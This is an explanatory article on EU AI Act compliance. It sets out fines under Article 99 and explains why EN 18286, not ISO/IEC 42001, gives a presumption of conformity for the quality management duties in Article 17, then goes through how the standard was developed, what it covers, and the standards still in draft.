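A provider that relied on the certificate alone would probably breach several duties. It might have no proper technical documentation, conformity assessment, declaration of conformity, CE marking or registration. Under Article 99, breaches of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The higher maximum of €35 million or 7% is for prohibited practices.

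For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever amount is lower, and the 2026 amendments extended this rule to slightly larger "small mid-cap" companies. A large provider with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small one with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000. Member states set the detailed rules on penalties and must also provide penalties for breaches that Article 99 doesn't list individually, such as failing to report a serious incident.

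A company that presents the certificate as proof of compliance when an authority requests information could face a separate fine for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. The fine can reach €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same rule for smaller companies.

The certificate might help to reduce a fine. Authorities must take into account the technical and organisational measures a company has taken, and a working management system could count in its favour. They must also consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and the system's records could harm the company on that point. If its risk assessment showed that the software disadvantaged older applicants and managers approved the sale anyway, the company would struggle to argue that it didn't know.

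## Which standard does give a presumption of conformity, and why is it not ISO/IEC 42001?

The standard that gives a presumption of conformity is EN 18286:2026, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, and it appears to be the only standard cited under the AI Act so far. It covers the quality management system required by Article 17 and little else. The Commission considered the goals of ISO/IEC 42001 different from those of the Act, so it did not choose that standard for this role.

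### How EN 18286 came about

CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards organisations, set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The committee's experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and advisers but do not draft the standards.

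The Commission made its formal request, C(2023)3215 (M/593), on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and quality management. The Commission amended it in 2025, after the Act had become law, with C(2025)3871 (M/613).

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. By 2024, the experts were already finding it hard to agree on what the new standards should cover, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by staff of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

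In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the stage at which national members and others can comment, it could skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would then deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but a standard may be published with a real problem that a company had already pointed out during the enquiry.

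EN 18286 was further along than the other drafts. Its enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), and it did go through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) puts the approval in June, while Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives 12 July as the date of adoption. The June date probably refers to the vote and the July date to the formal step after it.

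The Commission then reviewed the standard and cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Guides written before 14 October 2026 often state that no harmonised standard exists for the AI Act, which was legally correct at the time but is now out of date.

### Why the Commission asked for a new standard

European standards bodies prefer to build on international standards where they can. Danish Standards calls this principle "international first", but says the international standard must fit the Act's objectives and cover the same types of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate. In May 2024, the European AI Office, the Commission's AI department, held a webinar on the Act's approach to risk. The programme, given in ANI's *European AI Office Hosts Webinar* (2024), included the question of whether standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 were sufficient.

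The Joint Research Centre's brief, which cites that webinar, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act". The brief gives its seven authors' own views, not an official position, but the Commission has since said the same in its FAQ. Danish Standards also told webinar participants that a "homegrown European standard", not ISO/IEC 42001, would provide a presumption of conformity.

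The brief gives two main reasons, which apply to ISO and IEC's work on AI in general. One is that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For example, a lender might decide that a few wrongly refused loans are a small risk to its business, although each refusal can be serious for the applicant.

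This criticism is only partly fair to ISO/IEC 42001, which also requires organisations to assess the effects on people. But each organisation sets its own limits for those risks, whereas a provider can't opt out of a legal requirement.

The other reason is that ISO and IEC's standards often deal with organisations, while the Act regulates products. The Joint Research Centre wanted standards that cover an AI system from its first design to its use after sale, with requirements clear enough to verify. It also pointed out that documents containing only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

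According to the brief, ISO/IEC 42001 still has relevant technical and organisational clauses that a new European standard could refer to.

#### The example of medical devices

An ISO standard can become a harmonised standard, as ISO 13485, on quality management for medical devices, did in its European edition, EN ISO 13485. The Commission still cites other ISO standards for medical devices, and DQS reports that a June 2026 decision included standards from the EN ISO 10993 series on biological evaluation.

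ISO 13485 was better suited to this role because ISO wrote it for regulated products. Its full title ends with "Requirements for regulatory purposes", and the title of EN 18286 uses similar wording. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, is also meant for organisations whose systems face almost no legal requirements.

JTC 21 could in principle have adapted ISO/IEC 42001 instead of writing a new standard, since European standards bodies may adopt or adapt an international standard to meet a Commission request. But it would have had to add a good deal. In a comparison in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), three employees of the certification company BSI, find nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that corresponds to several parts of Article 17, such as the reporting of serious incidents.

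### How the two standards differ

Both standards deal with policies, responsibilities, competence, documents and reviews. They differ in what all this work is supposed to achieve:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Responsible management of AI in an organisation | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Main users | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Providers, mainly of high-risk AI systems |
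| Scope | The part of the organisation that it chooses | A defined set of AI systems |
| Controls | The organisation selects those it needs | Requirements follow Article 17 |
| Evidence | Mainly about the organisation's processes | Also about each AI system |

#### The meaning of quality

In ISO's general vocabulary for quality management, quality depends on how well something meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), quality instead means compliance with every AI Act requirement that applies to providers.

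Under EN 18286, CV-screening software that unlawfully disadvantages older applicants would be a poor product, even if employers like it because it is fast and cheap. A company that listened only to its customers might still regard it as a good one.

The draft also covers people who are not customers more clearly. It defines a complaint as a claim that an AI system breaks the applicable rules or causes harm, so a rejected applicant's objection can count as one. An annex describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights and estimate the effect on the people concerned.

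#### Work on each system

Under EN 18286, a provider can use one set of procedures for all its systems, but it needs evidence for each system. Naderi and colleagues describe the standard as having two layers. The organisational layer closely resembles ISO/IEC 42001. The product layer, for which ISO 13485 is the nearest model, includes design, testing, data, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and incidents.

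A company with three high-risk systems could therefore have one quality policy and one training programme, but it would have to specify requirements for each system, test it and monitor it after sale. Its ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might have looked at the development process in general and examined only one system as an example.

#### Clauses that correspond

Annex C of EN 18286 (Annex D in the October 2025 draft) maps the standard's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The table helps a certified company find existing procedures it can reuse, but a match doesn't make two clauses equivalent. For example, both standards require an organisation to define the scope of its management system. Under ISO/IEC 42001, that scope could be "the product development department", whereas EN 18286 requires the provider to identify the AI systems that the management system covers.

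Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high in six areas of general management: scope, documents, leadership, planning, support, and evaluation and improvement. They find the weakest match in controls for individual products. These are BSI's own ratings, and BSI sells audits and training to people moving from one standard to the other. But the ratings are consistent with what the two texts require, so a company should expect to keep most of its management procedures and do most of the new work in its engineering teams.

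### Why "EN" does not mean cited

CEN and CENELEC have also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 itself as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. This is likely to cause confusion, because a supplier can now truthfully say that it is certified to a European standard on AI management. The adoption did not change the text of the standard or give it legal effect under the AI Act.

The letters "EN" mean only that the European standards bodies have adopted a document as a European standard. Their members in 34 countries, including some outside the EU, must then publish it unchanged as a national standard. This is why the British edition of EN 18286 is numbered BS EN 18286, even though the AI Act isn't law in the United Kingdom.

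A standard can be European without being harmonised, and it gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it:

| Standard | European standard? | Harmonised standard? | Cited in the Official Journal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | Yes | No | No |
| EN 18286:2026 | Yes | Yes, for the AI Act | Yes, since 14 October 2026 |
| EN ISO 13485 | Yes | Yes, for medical device law | Yes |

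JTC 21's list of projects may add to the confusion. According to the Joint Research Centre, the list contained 37 activities "in support of the AI Act" in 2024, and some of these were adoptions of international standards. Such standards can be useful background for a provider, but being on the list doesn't give them legal effect.

Standards bodies use "harmonised" inconsistently. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the Act, while CEN's catalogue entry after the June vote marked it "Not Harmonized". Both make sense if CEN-CENELEC meant that the standard answered a Commission request and the catalogue entry referred to the Commission not having cited it yet. A buyer who wants to know whether a standard gives a presumption of conformity should check whether the Commission has cited it.

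On 23 July 2026, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced that the standard helped organisations "whilst providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". This was premature, because the Commission did not cite the standard until 12 weeks later. BSI's own webinar slides had correctly described it as "not yet cited" two days before the announcement. The claim was also too broad, because even now the presumption doesn't extend to the whole Act.

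### What EN 18286 covers

Annex ZA of EN 18286 lists only two legal requirements that the standard covers, both subject to conditions: Article 17(1), on the quality management system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to draw up the technical documentation before a system goes on sale and keep it up to date. The list omits the rest of Article 11(1), on what the documentation must contain and demonstrate.

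A provider that meets EN 18286 therefore gets no presumption that its training data are representative, that its software is accurate or that recruiters can override it. When CEN-CENELEC announced the approval, it said the standard "addresses" risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. A quality management system must include procedures for these subjects, but an AI system built under those procedures doesn't necessarily meet Articles 9 to 15.

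Naderi and colleagues explain that EN 18286 is not a risk management system, a procedure for assessing a product's conformity, or a replacement for sector-specific quality standards. A medical device maker can build EN 18286's requirements into its existing ISO 13485 system.

Most Annex III systems don't need a third-party conformity assessment, and deployers don't have to arrange one. Another of their slides, which promotes BSI's testing service, is misleading because it claims that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI will need one.

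Providers without high-risk systems can also use EN 18286, but it is less useful to them. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the clauses for such a provider, and another 37% after reinterpreting them. The remaining 16% or so, including the clauses on compliance strategy and monitoring after sale, lose their meaning because the legal duties behind them don't apply. ISO/IEC 42001 may well be the more natural choice for these providers and for companies that only use AI.

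#### Does the presumption reach Article 17?

The Act's wording leaves some doubt about the main benefit of EN 18286. The presumption in Article 40(1) covers the requirements for AI systems in Section 2, but Article 17 is in Section 3 and places a duty on the provider. Read literally, Article 40(1) gives no presumption for Article 17. The presumption could apply only to the first sentence of Article 11(1), which is in Section 2.

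However, the Commission asked for a standard on quality management, reviewed the result and cited it, and Annex ZA lists Article 17(1) first. The citation would have achieved very little if it had no effect on the article the standard was written for. The Commission evidently believes it does, but a court would have to interpret the Act, and the Commission can't extend Article 40(1) by citing a standard.

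A court is unlikely to settle this soon, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. The practical risk to providers seems small, since an authority would find it hard to argue that a quality management system was inadequate if it met a standard the Commission had approved for that purpose. Even without a formal presumption, conformity with EN 18286 would be much stronger evidence of compliance with Article 17 than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

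### The standards still to come

JTC 21 is writing separate standards for most of the requirements that EN 18286 leaves out. Naderi and colleagues listed five in July 2026, all of them still drafts, as the prefix "prEN" indicates:

| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Data governance | 10 | prEN 18284 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | prEN 18229-1 |
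| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |

CEN and CENELEC were aiming to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have cited any of these five. It cited EN 18286 about three months after that standard was adopted. At the same pace, a standard adopted at the end of 2026 could be cited in the spring of 2027, leaving providers of Annex III systems about eight months to apply it before their duties begin. A longer review or another delay in drafting would quickly use up that time.

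Even when all five standards are ready, they may not give providers fixed thresholds to meet. The Joint Research Centre thought standards could not set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. It expected them to set out how a provider should choose and justify suitable measures and thresholds. A company selling CV-screening software would still have to decide what error rate is acceptable, but it would have agreed criteria for making and defending that decision.

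Until then, the company can rely on a cited standard for its quality management system but has to demonstrate compliance on bias, accuracy and human oversight itself. A provider of biometric systems also can't avoid a notified body by applying EN 18286 alone, because that option depends on standards for the Section 2 requirements.

In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about how these standards are written. It argued that because private bodies were writing standards with far-reaching effects, the Commission should have done more to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable.

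The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She found that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026), but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Her office publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The decision does not affect the citation of EN 18286, but it could influence how openly JTC 21 finishes the remaining drafts.
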